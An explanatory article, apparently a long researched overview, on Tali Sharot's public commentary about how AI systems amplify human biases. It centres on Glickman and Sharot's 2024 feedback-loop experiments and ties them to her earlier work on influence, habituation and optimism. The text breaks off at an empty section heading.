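# Tali Sharot's public commentary on how AI shapes human beliefs

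## Who is Tali Sharot, and what did the 2024 study of AI and human bias find?

Tali Sharot is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies how emotion and motivation shape what people believe and decide. She is a professor at University College London (UCL), where she directs the Affective Brain Lab, and MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences lists her as an adjunct professor. According to the curriculum vitae on the Max Planck UCL Centre's *Tali Sharot* page, she has held her UCL chair since 2018 and has a first degree in psychology and economics from Tel Aviv University and a doctorate from New York University. The Affective Brain Lab's *Prof. Tali Sharot* page lists her three main books as *The Optimism Bias* (2011), *The Influential Mind* (2017) and *Look Again* (2024). The optimism bias is the tendency to expect better outcomes for oneself than the evidence supports. *The Influential Mind* is about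 how people change one another's minds. In *Look Again*, Sharot and Sunstein (2024) argue that habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated or constant, dulls people to both the bad and the good in their lives.

Sharot's public remarks on AI draw on experiments published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in December 2024, in a paper titled *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Its first author, Moshe Glickman, was a postdoctoral researcher in Sharot's lab and is now an assistant professor at Bar-Ilan University. He and Sharot tested whether people who work with a biased AI system become more biased themselves. They recruited 1,401 people through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 620 did the three main experiments and the rest did supplementary ones.

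Bias here means a systematic error in judgement in one direction, whereas noise is random inconsistency. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased, while one that gives a different reading each time you step on it is noisy. The worry behind the study is a human–AI feedback loop, in which people's slightly biased judgements train an AI system that exaggerates the bias and passes it back to people. Bias amplification is the growth of a bias at either stage, from training data to system or from system to user.

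### Twelve faces and a neural network

In experiment 1, 50 people each looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces came from a set of 50 images that changed gradually from sad to happy and were ranked 1 to 50, so every array had a true average. Glickman and Sharot also made a mirror version of each array, replacing a face of rank 21, for example, with one of rank 30. Exactly half of the arrays were therefore more sad, so any consistent departure from half in the answers was an error.

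Scoring each "more sad" answer as 1 and each "more happy" answer as 0, the formula for bias over n answers is:

Bias = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n − 0.5

where C is the score of each answer. Someone who calls 70% of the arrays sad has a bias of 0.2, and someone who calls 30% of them sad has a bias of −0.2. The 50 participants called 53.08% sad, a bias of about 0.03, or three percentage points. Most of it came early on. In the first block of trials the figure was 56.7%, and in the later blocks 51.9%.

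Glickman and Sharot then trained a convolutional neural network, a type of image-recognition system that learns from labelled examples, on the participants' 5,000 answers. The network classified 65.33% of 300 new arrays as more sad, although they were again half sad and half happy. Its bias was about 0.15, five times the participants' bias.

Fifty new participants first did 150 trials alone as a baseline, and called 49.9% of the arrays sad. They then did 300 more trials in six blocks. On each one they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same array, and could change their own. They switched about a third of the time (32.7%) when the network disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed.

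Switching after a disagreement shows only deference, so the more important measure was the answer people gave before they saw the network's answer for that array. In these first answers, participants called 50.7% of the arrays sad in the first block and 61.4% in the last, with an average of 56.3% over all six blocks. AI-induced bias, defined as a person's bias while working with the system minus their bias beforehand, therefore averaged 6.4 percentage points and reached about 11.5 in the last block. By then, people's own judgements were closer to the network's rate of 65% than to their own starting rate.

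These participants had no measurable bias at baseline, because a slight lean towards "sad" in their first block had worn off with practice. The network therefore gave them a bias, or brought back an old one, more than it enlarged one they still had. The experiment also ran the loop only once, from people to machine to people. Glickman and Sharot write of a "snowball effect", but nobody trained a second network on the answers of the people who had reached 61%, so the idea that the error keeps growing with each round is an extrapolation.

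### Why the network exaggerated the bias

The network called about 65% of the arrays sad, compared with about 53% in its training data. To find out why, Glickman and Sharot retrained the network on four different sets of labels. Three of the sets had the same three-point lean towards "sad" but differed in how well the labels matched the faces.

| Training labels | Share of labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias of the trained network |
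|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| True answers with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| The participants' answers | 63% | 3% | 15% |
| Random answers with a lean to "sad" | 50% | 3% | 50% |

With clean labels, a 3% bias stayed at 3%. With random labels it grew to 50%, which means that the network called every single array sad. The reason is arithmetical. Training rewards a network for matching its labels. Suppose the faces carry no information about the label, and 53% of the labels are "sad". A network that answers "sad" a fraction p of the time will then match the labels at a rate of

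0.53p + 0.47(1 − p) = 0.47 + 0.06p

which is highest when p = 1. Always answering "sad" is the best available policy, and it is right 53% of the time. That is the accuracy the network in fact reached against its random labels.

The participants' answers fell between the two extremes. People were correct on only 63% of the arrays, so their labels held some information about the faces and a lot of noise. The network could use the faces when they were clear, but when they were ambiguous, the small surplus of "sad" labels tipped its decision toward "sad" every time. Networks of other designs behaved similarly. The network trained on human answers was slightly more accurate than the participants, with 66% of its test arrays correct, even though it was several times as biased.

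### The AI's answers and the AI's name

Because people also influence each other, Glickman and Sharot built a second chain with only people in it. In place of the network, 50 people studied 100 arrays alongside the original participants' answers, then judged ten new arrays by themselves. They called 54.8% of the new arrays sad, which was not statistically different from the rate among the people they had learned from. They had seen far fewer examples than the network's 5,000, but the gap between people and network remained in a supplementary experiment that gave both identical training data.

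Another group of 50 then followed the same procedure with these human answers. They learned no bias, calling 50.6% of arrays sad at baseline and 51.5% during the interaction. That difference is well within chance, and the rate did not rise over time. They also deferred far less, changing their answer in 11.3% of disagreements.

By itself this comparison leaves the cause open. The network's answers were more biased than the human ones, and probably more consistent, but participants also knew that they came from an AI. Two more groups of 50 separated these explanations by means of false labels. One group saw the network's answers and heard that they came from another participant. The other saw human answers and heard that they came from an AI. (One sentence in the paper's results section gives this last condition the same description as the one before it; the methods section has it right.)

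| Source of the answers | Label on the answers | Switched when the answers disagreed | Rise in "sad" judgements over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The label had a very large effect on switching. People gave way to answers labelled as AI about twice as often as to those labelled as human, or more, whoever had really produced them. The source of the answers mattered more for the bias that people carried into their own later judgements. It had a clear effect across the whole session, while the label's effect appeared only as a difference that widened from block to block. Glickman and Sharot therefore attribute the learned bias primarily to the character of the AI's judgements and secondarily to how people perceive AI.

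In a companion review, *AI-induced hyper-learning in humans*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) develop the same account. They argue that people may learn faster from AI than from one another for three reasons: its output has a high signal-to-noise ratio, it can process enough data to produce persuasive arguments, and people believe it has superior knowledge in some domains. The face experiment is relevant to the first and third reasons but not the second, because the network gave a one-word verdict without a reason. Glickman and Sharot add that learning from a source one believes to be better can be rational, even when the source is biased.

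### Moving dots: biased, noisy and accurate algorithms

If a bias is easy to learn because it is consistent, then an algorithm whose errors are just as large but go in no particular direction should not bias people's judgement. Experiment 2 tested this with 120 people, who watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. After 30 trials alone, they did 30 with each of three algorithms, in varying order. The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage. The biased one overestimated it by 25 points on average. The noisy one was also off by about 25 points on average, but in both directions. The experimenters wrote fixed rules for all three but told participants that each was a trained AI.

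The procedure ruled out simple copying. Participants gave their own estimate and then divided the weight between themselves and the algorithm before its answer for that trial appeared. With w as the weight a person kept, the joint estimate was:

Joint estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × algorithm's estimate

If someone estimated 53% and gave that estimate a weight of 0.4, and the algorithm then answered 73%, their final answer would be 65%. People could base the weight only on their opinion of the algorithm from earlier trials. Bias was again measured from their own unaided estimates.

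That estimate was too high by 0.62 points at baseline, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 2.66 points alongside the biased algorithm. With the noisy and accurate algorithms, it did not differ reliably from baseline. So people picked up a bias from errors in one direction, but not from scattered errors of the same size. The effect was small, about two points from an algorithm that was off by 25, but people had only 30 trials with it. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with only the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their bias averaged 5.03 points and grew by about one point per block.

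The same kind of learning also made people more accurate. When participants worked with the accurate algorithm, the average size of their errors fell from 15.03 points to 13.48. This was a bigger improvement than with either of the other algorithms, so practice is unlikely to explain it. Another 50 people who worked only with the accurate algorithm improved by 3.55 points, and they too kept improving from block to block.

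Afterwards the 120 participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much each algorithm had influenced their responses. They rated the accurate algorithm's influence about a point higher than the biased one's, and their ratings of the biased and noisy algorithms did not differ significantly. Yet Glickman and Sharot estimated that the biased algorithm had made participants more biased by as much as the accurate one had made them more accurate, so participants had largely missed the biased algorithm's effect.

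This finding needs slightly more caution than the others because it compares a shift in bias with a drop in error, which are different quantities. Glickman and Sharot put them on a common scale in two ways and found no difference with either. One way was to express each change as a percentage of its baseline value, which is unreliable when the baseline bias is close to zero. The ratings for the biased and noisy algorithms avoid that problem. People judged the two about equally influential, although only one of them had shifted their estimates.

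### Pictures of financial managers

Faces and dots allow exact measurement, but counting dots is not an everyday task. For experiment 3, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used system that makes images from written descriptions, for colour headshots of a financial manager. Of the 100 images they used, 85 showed White men, according to the majority view of 30 independent raters. Men of all races hold only 44.3% of such jobs in the United States, according to the labour statistics they cite.

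One hundred people then took part, half of them in a control group. On each of 100 trials, they saw six real faces, a man and a woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black), and clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. The main group then saw 100 sets of three Stable Diffusion images for 1.5 seconds per set, about as long as people look at a picture while scrolling on a phone. The control group saw abstract fractal patterns instead. Everyone then repeated the first task.

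Choices of White men rose from 32.4% to 38.2% in the main group, while they went from 28.4% to 27.3% in the control group. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant (P = 0.02), and a follow-up with a slightly altered task gave the same result.

"Bias" has a looser meaning here than in the other experiments, because there is no correct answer to which stranger looks most like a financial manager. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge this, and argue from demographic data that a neutral judge would not choose White men so often. The control condition, which used fractals, rules out repetition of the task as the cause of the shift, but it doesn't test whether the shift had anything to do with AI. Ordinary photographs in which 85% of the managers were White men might have shifted people's choices just as much. AI's role in this case is to supply the skewed images, and Glickman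 and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images circulate online. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a later experiment closer to actual hiring decisions, in which 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated language models that had different degrees of racial bias.

### The limits Glickman and Sharot set

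Glickman and Sharot do not claim that all AI systems are biased or that working with AI always creates bias. The loop needs an initial bias, and in experiment 2, accurate AI output made people more accurate. On this view, reducing a system's bias might also reduce its users' bias. They are particularly concerned about children, whose knowledge they consider more malleable, but every participant in the study was an adult.

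Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the effect lasts. Their participants used each system for only one session, and persistence may depend on the length of exposure, how noticeable the bias is, and what a person thinks of AI. An earlier psychology experiment, published in *Scientific Reports* in October 2023, found that a bias people pick up from an AI model can persist after they stop using it, according to Scientific American. Glickman and Sharot argue that even a temporary effect could matter because so many people now use such systems. They suggest making people more aware that an AI system may be biased, and say this remedy needs testing.

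## What has Sharot said in public about AI's effect on judgement?

Sharot gives many interviews, mostly about happiness, habits and persuasion, but her remarks on AI and judgement are few and short. The most direct is a three-sentence statement from December 2024, when the *Nature Human Behaviour* paper came out. An interview from the year before shows how she understood language models. A podcast from the month after the paper contains most of her practical advice about bias, though little of it concerns AI.

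### July 2023: systems that learn but do not think

In *Artificial General Intelligence remains a distant dream despite LLM boom*, a feature published by the technology news site The Register on 4 July 2023, Clark (2023) asked cognitive scientists about technology companies' claims about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A Microsoft team had described one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-4, as an early and incomplete artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks.

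Andrea Martin, who leads a Max Planck research group on language and computation, called AGI a "red herring" and objected to the notion of general intelligence. Sharot was more willing to use the word "intelligence", which she defined as the ability to learn and to acquire knowledge and skills. She said language models could do this, and gave coding as an example of a skill they had acquired. She thought people were confusing intelligence with being human, and said the models were not human "in any sense".

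Sharot was blunter about whether language models think, telling Clark, "The way that I see it, they are not thinking at all." She said that they reflect things back, and that people might be doing the same, though she did not believe so. Clark also writes that AI systems lack agency, presumably paraphrasing her. Her quoted remarks include no argument that the models don't think and no test that would distinguish reflecting from thinking, so the claim is an expert's opinion.

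The article's predictions came from other people, not Sharot, and the headline's phrase "distant dream" is not hers either. Caswell Barry, a UCL neuroscientist, expected OpenAI's approach to reach its limits sooner or later, partly because the company had already used so much of the easily accessible text on the internet. Grady Booch, a software engineer, had written on Twitter that AGI would not arrive in our lifetime. Both were judging the technology of GPT-4's day, and AI systems have since advanced far beyond it.

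The interview was about what AI is, and Sharot did not discuss its effect on users, but her two claims fit the later experiments well. The network in the face experiment could bias people without thinking, because it only had to learn from their answers. The word "reflecting" fits less well if applied to bias, because a mirror would have returned the participants' three-point lean at its original size.

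Later that year, on 10 November, the financial news outlet Citywire published an article with a headline about AI making biases worse. The Affective Brain Lab lists it among articles that feature the lab's research. The listing does not prove that Sharot commented for the article, and the headline is not evidence of her views.

### December 2024: the three-step statement

The paper appeared on 18 December 2024, and Sharot supplied a statement for general readers. Different outlets printed the same sentences, which suggests they used a prepared text rather than separate interviews. The Debrief's *Researchers Reveal Startling Psychology Behind How AI Biases Affect Humans* includes all three sentences.

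Sharot says that because people are inherently biased, an AI system trained on human data learns their biases. The system then tends, in her words, to "exploit and amplify these biases to improve its prediction accuracy". People who interact with the biased system can become even more biased themselves, so tiny biases in the original data may grow through what Sharot calls "a potential snowball effect".

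In the middle step, a bias can improve accuracy because accuracy here means how well the face network predicts people's answers. The network predicted them better by leaning towards "sad" whenever the faces were unclear. "Exploit" here describes what training rewards and doesn't imply intention.

Sharot hedged her press statement: AI "tends to" amplify, people "can" become more biased, and the snowball effect is "potential". In the paper's abstract, Glickman and Sharot are less guarded, describing a mechanism "triggering a snowball effect where small errors in judgement escalate into much larger ones". The press statement describes the experiment better, because the experiment went through the loop only once.

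In her statement, Sharot did not mention that many participants were unaware of how far the AI had influenced them, which according to Glickman and Sharot made them more susceptible to it. She also did not mention that accurate AI can improve people's judgement. Glickman made that point in a separate quotation, while also calling for AI systems to be as unbiased and accurate as possible.

Shorter reports blurred who had said what. The main finding in the full statement is the psychological effect on users, but Chip Chick's *AI Systems Don’t Just Reflect Our Biases, They Amplify Them*, from February 2025, uses Glickman's words for that effect and quotes Sharot only on how AI picks up and amplifies human bias. Someone who read only that article could think Sharot was criticising biased machines and had left the psychology to a colleague.

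### January 2025: advice about bias, with AI at the edge of it

Three weeks later Sharot appeared on the Decision Education Podcast. The Alliance for Decision Education, which wants schools to teach children how to make decisions, produces the podcast for listeners who want to make better decisions themselves. Duke's *The Neuroscience of Optimism with Dr. Tali Sharot* includes an AI-generated transcript with some errors, so its exact wording is less reliable than its general meaning.

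The conversation was mainly about optimism, and AI came up only in passing, in a comparison of what people expect AI to do to jobs in general and to their own. But Sharot did tell Duke that by "bias" she meant systematic errors in judgement, which can also have benefits. Part of the trouble with the word, she said, is that people associate it with social bias and inequality. The face and dot experiments measured bias in Sharot's sense, and much of the December statement was about bias in that sense too, not just racism or sexism.

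She also used the Sydney Opera House, which took years longer and cost far more than planned, to explain why the word "systematic" matters. She said each person involved underestimated their own part slightly, perhaps by a few weeks. These errors added up because they all ran in the same direction, whereas they would have cancelled out if some people had guessed too low and others too high. Sharot was talking about people here, but the dot experiment's comparison of biased and noisy algorithms uses the same distinction.

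Sharot starts from the premise that evolution has ingrained the optimism bias and the confirmation bias (the tendency to seek out and believe whatever supports one's existing views), and that both are very hard to change. She therefore recommends changing behaviour rather than beliefs. She suggests that people learn which biases they are likely to have, work out what harm these could do, and set up a rule or incentive to prevent it. A cyclist who is too confident to wear a helmet could donate to a charity they dislike after every ride without one. A company owner, who is bound to be optimistic about the business, could ask people with no stake in it what they conclude from the data.

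Confirmation bias leads people to follow others who resemble them, and they may pick up false information about health as a result. In one of her examples, Sharot suggested that they seek out different voices themselves or "use an algorithm that automatically will get you exposure" to other influences. Such an algorithm would work against a bias the user already has, whereas the one in the December statement passes a bias on to its user. The two ideas are compatible, since the 2024 experiments found that an algorithm's effect on people depended on what it showed them. But Sharot made the suggestion in passing, without naming a product or citing a trial, and an algorithm that chooses opposing views could have a slant of its own.

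Sharot did not apply the advice to people who work with AI, and it does not transfer easily. Participants in the face experiment recorded their own judgement before seeing the network's answer on every trial, and their first answers still drifted towards the network's, so that precaution may not be enough. Her suggestion of consulting someone with no stake looks more promising. The equivalent would be a colleague who had not been using the same system, though nobody tested this in the 2024 study.

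### Later appearances

Later in January 2025, Sharot spoke at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, on a 36-minute panel about voters' loss of faith in democracy with Richard Edelman, Tirana Hassan and the moderator, Rahul Kanwal. The World Economic Forum's *Renewing the Promise of Democracy* describes the subject as trust in institutions, and Business Today's *Democracy At The Crossroads* (2025) describes Sharot's part as a neuroscientist's view of voter psychology. Neither description mentions AI. Dolan's summary, in *Breaking beliefism*, of a 4 July 2025 episode with Sharot doesn't mention it either. That episode was about beliefs, emotions, habits and lying.

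A podcast episode from the end of 2025, The Giants Shoulder's *#83 Meet The Leading Behavioural Change Neuroscientist for 2026* (2026), came closer to the subject. Its closing segment of about 16 minutes covers deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio made with AI), virtual reality and "truth bias", the tendency to assume that what one sees or hears is true. According to the show notes, the episode explains why corrections fail, and social media may be the "amygdala of the internet", after a part of the brain involved in emotional arousal. The notes are publicity, and they show only that the episode covered the topic, not what Sharot argued about it or whether the amygdala comparison is hers.

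The Affective Brain Lab also lists a *Nature* article of 5 February 2025 about the internet, AI and memory, and two podcasts from 2026, Thriving Minds (29 January) and Something You Should Know (28 February). As with Citywire, the listings alone don't show that Sharot said anything about AI.

Sharot's Affective Brain Lab is also linked to a university programme in this area, the UCL Minds and Machines Initiative. The lab's home page advertises the initiative and its new PhD programme, and the *Join Us* page lists the initiative as one of four affiliations that will benefit the lab's doctoral students. The others are UCL's Department of Experimental Psychology, UCL's Max Planck centre, and MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Neither page lists a post for Sharot in the initiative, so they don't show that she founded or directs it.

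### What Sharot recommends, and what she leaves out

Sharot says very little in these remarks about how AI should be reformed. The clearest message for developers is the call for accurate and unbiased systems, which in the press coverage came from Glickman. In their paper, he and Sharot suggest more tentatively that a less biased system might make its users less biased.

Sharot offers more advice for users, most of it general. The paper proposes making people more aware that AI may be biased. In the podcast, Sharot described awareness as a first step that lets people set up rules and incentives against their own errors. Duke said more strongly that knowing about confirmation bias will not stop anyone from having it. If the same is true of bias picked up from AI, a warning label on a chatbot would achieve little by itself. Sharot also favours teaching children how people make decisions, which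 she thinks is especially important now because of the internet and social media, though she did not mention AI in that answer.

She offers policymakers even less. She told Duke that there are also ways to counter biases at the company and government level, but gave no details. In these remarks, she does not call for audits of AI systems, disclosure rules or limits on the use of AI in hiring, medicine or the courts.

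She is also quiet about the larger dangers that dominate public argument over AI. Clark's article opened with warnings of existential risk, mass unemployment and killer drones, but Sharot's quotations in it concern only intelligence and thought. Her later remarks do not discuss the loss of human control over AI, its use in weapons or cyberattacks, or companies and governments that might deliberately build systems to change people's minds. The last of these is close to her own research. The bias she described in her December statement enters AI by accident, through data that ordinary people produced, and she does not say whether bias added on purpose would need a different remedy.

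## How does Sharot's view of AI relate to the work on influence, optimism and habituation?

Sharot studied persuasion, optimism and habituation for years before she ran experiments on AI, and the older work overlaps with the new in several places. Most of the overlaps are similarities between findings that Sharot has not connected herself. She makes the connection most clearly in a hopeful remark about AI from when she was promoting *Look Again*.

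### Influence without argument

In *The Influential Mind*, Sharot argues mainly that facts alone seldom change a belief. People judge new information against what they already think and what they want to be true, so someone with a firm opinion tends to accept the evidence that supports it and find fault with the rest. Sharot recommends starting from something both sides want. Studies showing that a vaccine doesn't cause autism may not persuade parents who fear that it does, but those parents may respond to a reminder of the diseases it prevents. Emotion, incentives and a sense of control also have much of the influence that people expect evidence to have.

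The AI experiments fit this loosely, because they too produced influence without argument. In the face experiment, people saw the network's one-word verdict hundreds of times and drifted towards it. But they didn't face the main obstacle described in the book, an existing belief they wanted to defend. They had no cherished opinion about whether twelve faces were sad on average, and gave nothing up by changing their minds. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how easily a bias forms when people have no reason to resist, but weak evidence about beliefs they want to defend. The pictures of financial managers come a little closer, since people already have ideas about who does that job, but those pictures pushed people towards a familiar stereotype rather than away from it.

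Sharot's press statement about the study doesn't mention the book's argument, so this connection is only a resemblance. The book is also in some tension with Glickman and Sharot's review, which lists persuasive arguments among the sources of AI's influence. If the book is right, better arguments should do least to persuade people who have already made up their minds.

### How small lies grew

Sharot's best-known work on habituation is an experiment on dishonesty from October 2016, with Neil Garrett as lead author. According to Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, 80 adults looked at large photographs of a glass jar that held between £15 and £35 in pennies. They then advised a partner, played by an actor, on how much money was in the jar. The partner had supposedly seen a smaller picture for only one second.

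In one condition, both people did best if the partner's estimate was accurate, so the participant had no reason to lie. In others, the experimenters changed the incentives without, as far as the participant knew, telling the partner. A participant might earn more the further the partner overestimated, for example, while the partner still earned money for accuracy. Because the same jars appeared in every condition, the researchers could work out the size of each lie without telling anyone to lie or asking anyone to confess:

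Lie = advice when lying pays − advice about the same jar when honesty pays

Among the first 55 participants, the average lie was about £7 when it benefited the participant at the partner's expense and about £13 when it benefited both. In both cases, the lies grew over 60 trials. The other 25 participants took part in a follow-up, which included a condition where lying helped the partner and made no difference to the participant. People lied in that condition too, but their lies did not grow reliably.

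Twenty-five of the first group did the task in a brain scanner. The researchers looked at regions that earlier studies had associated with emotion, chiefly the amygdala. Since the lies were getting bigger, they measured the response per pound of lying:

Drop in response = (activity ÷ size of lie) on the last trial − (activity ÷ size of lie) on this trial

When activity per pound dropped more, the next lie tended to grow more. For example, if a £2 lie produces 10 units of activity and a £4 lie then produces 12, total activity has risen, but activity per pound has fallen from 5 to 3.

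Sharot tells a simpler version in public. *‘Just because we are used to something, doesn’t make it OK’* (Gledhill, 2024), an interview in The Psychologist, quotes her as saying that the more the volunteers lied, "the quieter their amygdala became". In the study, activity in these regions weakened relative to the size of the lie, rather than simply falling as the session went on. The scans also could not show what anyone felt, so fading guilt is an interpretation. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist at the University of Reading who had no part in the study, told Scientific American that the brain findings needed replication in a larger sample.

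### Further along the plank

Garrett suggested in 2016 that the same mechanism might lie behind escalating risk-taking. Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, tested the idea with virtual reality. In their main experiment, 160 people rode a virtual lift several hundred feet up to a plank in mid-air. After each of 15 rides, they had 20 seconds to do whatever they liked, starting from the lift door. Before each ride, they rated their anxiety and excitement from 0 to 10.

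People walked further as the trials went on, while both emotions faded. Only 8 of the 159 people in the analysis reached the end on their first attempt. When the researchers put the virtual plank at ground level for another 30 people, 29 reached the end on their first attempt, so the main group was probably not just learning to walk on a plank.

People whose anxiety or excitement faded fastest also tended to increase their risk-taking fastest. Haj-Ali and colleagues suggest that anxiety holds people back, so they take bigger risks as it fades, whereas people who miss their initial excitement may take a bigger risk to get it back. How anxious people were at the start did not predict how quickly their risk-taking grew.

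The relationship was modest. Differences in how fast anxiety faded account for about 6% of the variation in escalation, and the figure for excitement is about 3%. Haj-Ali and colleagues stress that the study is correlational. Its measures of emotion are self-reports because the equipment for recording skin responses broke down after 53 participants. They cite an extensive review, *Look Again*, that found only one other study directly measuring the link between emotional habituation and decisions, the penny-jar experiment. Both studies and the review come from Sharot and her collaborators.

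Glickman worked on both the plank study and the AI study, but the plank paper makes no connection to AI.

### Getting used to falsehood

*Look Again* applies habituation to life outside the laboratory. Sharot wrote it with Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who, TIME notes, ran the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs under President Obama. She told Gledhill that the book grew out of the dishonesty study, and that she had first planned to call it *Adapting to Demons* and focus on misinformation. She argues that people stop reacting emotionally to falsehoods and discrimination once these become constant, and are then less likely to resist them. Her example was Donald Trump's first term as president, when his false public claims rose from almost five a day in the first hundred days to more than 19 a day by the end. Those figures don't establish that the public's habituation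 caused the increase.

The remedy for habituation is to make the familiar noticeable again. Sharot said that when Sweden switched to driving on the right, accidents fell by 40% because drivers no longer took the roads for granted, and that the rate took two years to return to normal. She also spoke of "dishabituation entrepreneurs", people who don't fully get used to a bad situation and so may help change it.

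Here Sharot did make a connection to AI, when Gledhill asked about the book's last chapter, on technology that might help people see their own lives afresh. Sharot replied that she was very interested in AI and saw great potential in it "to look into other people's worlds". She added that what people found there might be revolting or thrilling, but either could change how they saw their own situation.

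That was in February 2024, ten months before the *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, whose results complicate that hope. An AI system can widen someone's view only if its output is more varied than what they already see. The financial managers in Stable Diffusion's images were less varied than those in the real profession, and people who looked at the images narrowed their choices.

### Two kinds of snowball

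Sharot has compared lies, risks and AI bias to a snowball. The comparison describes all three well, because in each case small steps lead to larger ones, but the explanations for this differ.

| Experiment | What grew | Proposed cause | What people gained by going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penny jars | Size of lies | A weaker emotional response to each pound of lying | Money |
| Virtual plank | Distance walked | Fading anxiety and excitement | Perhaps a thrill |
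| Faces judged alongside a network | Share of arrays called sad | Learning from a consistent signal | Nothing |

In the first two experiments, people's own earlier acts made the next one easier. In the face experiment, the influence came from a network whose answers were biased in one direction. Self-interest played no part there, whereas the lies grew only when lying served the person's own interests.

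Learning and habituation also lead to different predictions. Learning needs a consistent signal, which is why the noisy algorithm in the dots experiment left people unbiased. It should also level off somewhere near the source's own rate, which the face network's users had nearly reached by the last block. Fading emotion gives no reason to expect a levelling off at that rate. Glickman and Sharot did not measure emotion in the AI study, so habituation could still have some role, but it isn't needed to explain their results.

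Habituation may matter more over months of ordinary use. Someone who has grown used to an AI system's mistakes might stop checking for them. Sharot made a similar point about social media when she told Gledhill that the effect of anything constant is hard to notice, and that the only way to discover it is to change one's habits and see what happens. Participants in the dots experiment largely missed the biased algorithm's effect on them, so the advice might suit AI users too. A radiologist, for instance, could read some scans without the software and compare the results. Sharot did not extend the advice to AI, and the 2024 study did not test it.

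### Other people's jobs

The Affective Brain Lab lists two articles from autumn 2026 that connect optimism with AI. One, from 29 September, is headlined "Workers worry AI will take jobs – just not theirs". The other, published in The Herald Business on 15 October, has a headline calling for optimism in the face of the climate crisis, AI and inequality. The list gives only titles and dates, not what Sharot said or whether she spoke to the reporters, so neither headline can be taken as her opinion. The contrast in the first headline, between workers' worry about jobs in general and their lack of worry about their own, also came up in her podcast conversation with Duke in January 2025.

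In a Pew Research Center survey cited by the Phoenix Center, about three in four employed adults in the United States expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, but only about a third expected one on their own work. Some researchers attribute this kind of contrast to optimism bias. In Poland Insight's *AI Won’t Replace Me*, the psychologist Muniak applies the theory of "unrealistic optimism" to Polish attitudes and says people shift the risk from themselves and those close to them onto ever more distant groups.

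The Phoenix Center is more careful, pointing out that workers often have no first-hand basis for judging what AI will do to their own tasks. The two Pew answers also don't establish optimism bias, because that bias is an error and both answers can be right. If AI transformed a third of all jobs, it would have a major impact on workers in general, but the other two-thirds of workers would be right to expect no such impact on themselves. To show a bias, researchers would need to ask people about the same outcome for themselves and for the average worker, or wait and compare the forecasts with what happened.

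More recent surveys suggest that few US workers expect AI to take over most of their own work, though concern about job loss is growing. According to the Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, the share of US workers concerned about losing their job to AI rose from 5% at the end of 2024 to just over 10% a year later. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, found that only 5% of US workers think AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, compared with more than half of Anthropic's own staff. The difference could reflect optimism among workers in general, but it could equally reflect the staff's different jobs, greater knowledge of AI or excessive faith in their own products. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment,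 so they did not see their own prospects as wholly separate from everyone else's.

One result looks more like the optimism that Sharot studies. Her earlier experiments found that people revise their expectations more readily after good news than after bad, although other psychologists have disputed the method. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, with dates between 2026 and 2060. The earlier dates made people only slightly more worried. They may have been reluctant to take in bad news, or they may have doubted the forecasts.

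### Labels and trust buttons

Before the AI paper, Sharot had proposed two remedies for problems with online information. In November 2024 she and Christopher Kelly, whom TIME describes as a Stanford postdoctoral fellow studying digital media and mental health, argued in the magazine that the internet needs content labels. Like nutrition labels on food, these would show people how a web page is likely to affect their mood or knowledge before they open it. The Affective Brain Lab has also released a preprint on a browser plug-in that supplies such labels in real time.

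The other remedy, from 2023, is a pair of buttons marked "trust" and "distrust". Sharot's team built an imitation of Twitter and added the buttons to the usual ones. She told Gledhill that people used them to separate true posts from false ones three times more than they used buttons such as "like". Participants also began to post more true items than false ones, because doing so earned them trust, and the spread of misinformation fell by half. Sharot expected a smaller effect on a real platform, but thought even a cut of 10% or 15% would be worthwhile. She contacted Facebook about the results but got no reply.

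Sharot prefers this approach to teaching users to spot falsehoods, because it's hard to know what is true and she thinks the platform should be responsible. The same principle applied to AI would make developers responsible for the accuracy of their systems. But she proposed the labels for web browsing and the buttons for social media, and in the Gledhill interview she discussed the buttons and AI without connecting them.

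Neither remedy would transfer easily to AI. A label that only identified an answer as AI-generated could backfire, since participants in the face experiment deferred far more often to answers labelled that way. Trust buttons depend on users being able to tell true from false, but users who have absorbed a system's bias would tend to trust its biased answers. Training the system on those clicks would feed the bias back into it.

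## How was the study reported, and do the public claims hold up?

Many early reports of the study drew on a news release from UCL. TUN's *Study Reveals AI Systems Amplify Human Biases, Prompting Feedback Loop* attributes its quotations from Sharot and Glickman to the release, and The Debrief prints most of the same sentences, so the two reports give a fair idea of what the release said. Both put the number of participants at over 1,200, as does L'Indipendente's Italian report of 20 December, *Come i pregiudizi dell'intelligenza artificiale rafforzano quelli degli umani* (2024). The total in the paper is 1,401. Leaving out one supplementary experiment of 200 people would account for the lower figure, but none of the reports explains it.

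### The coverage

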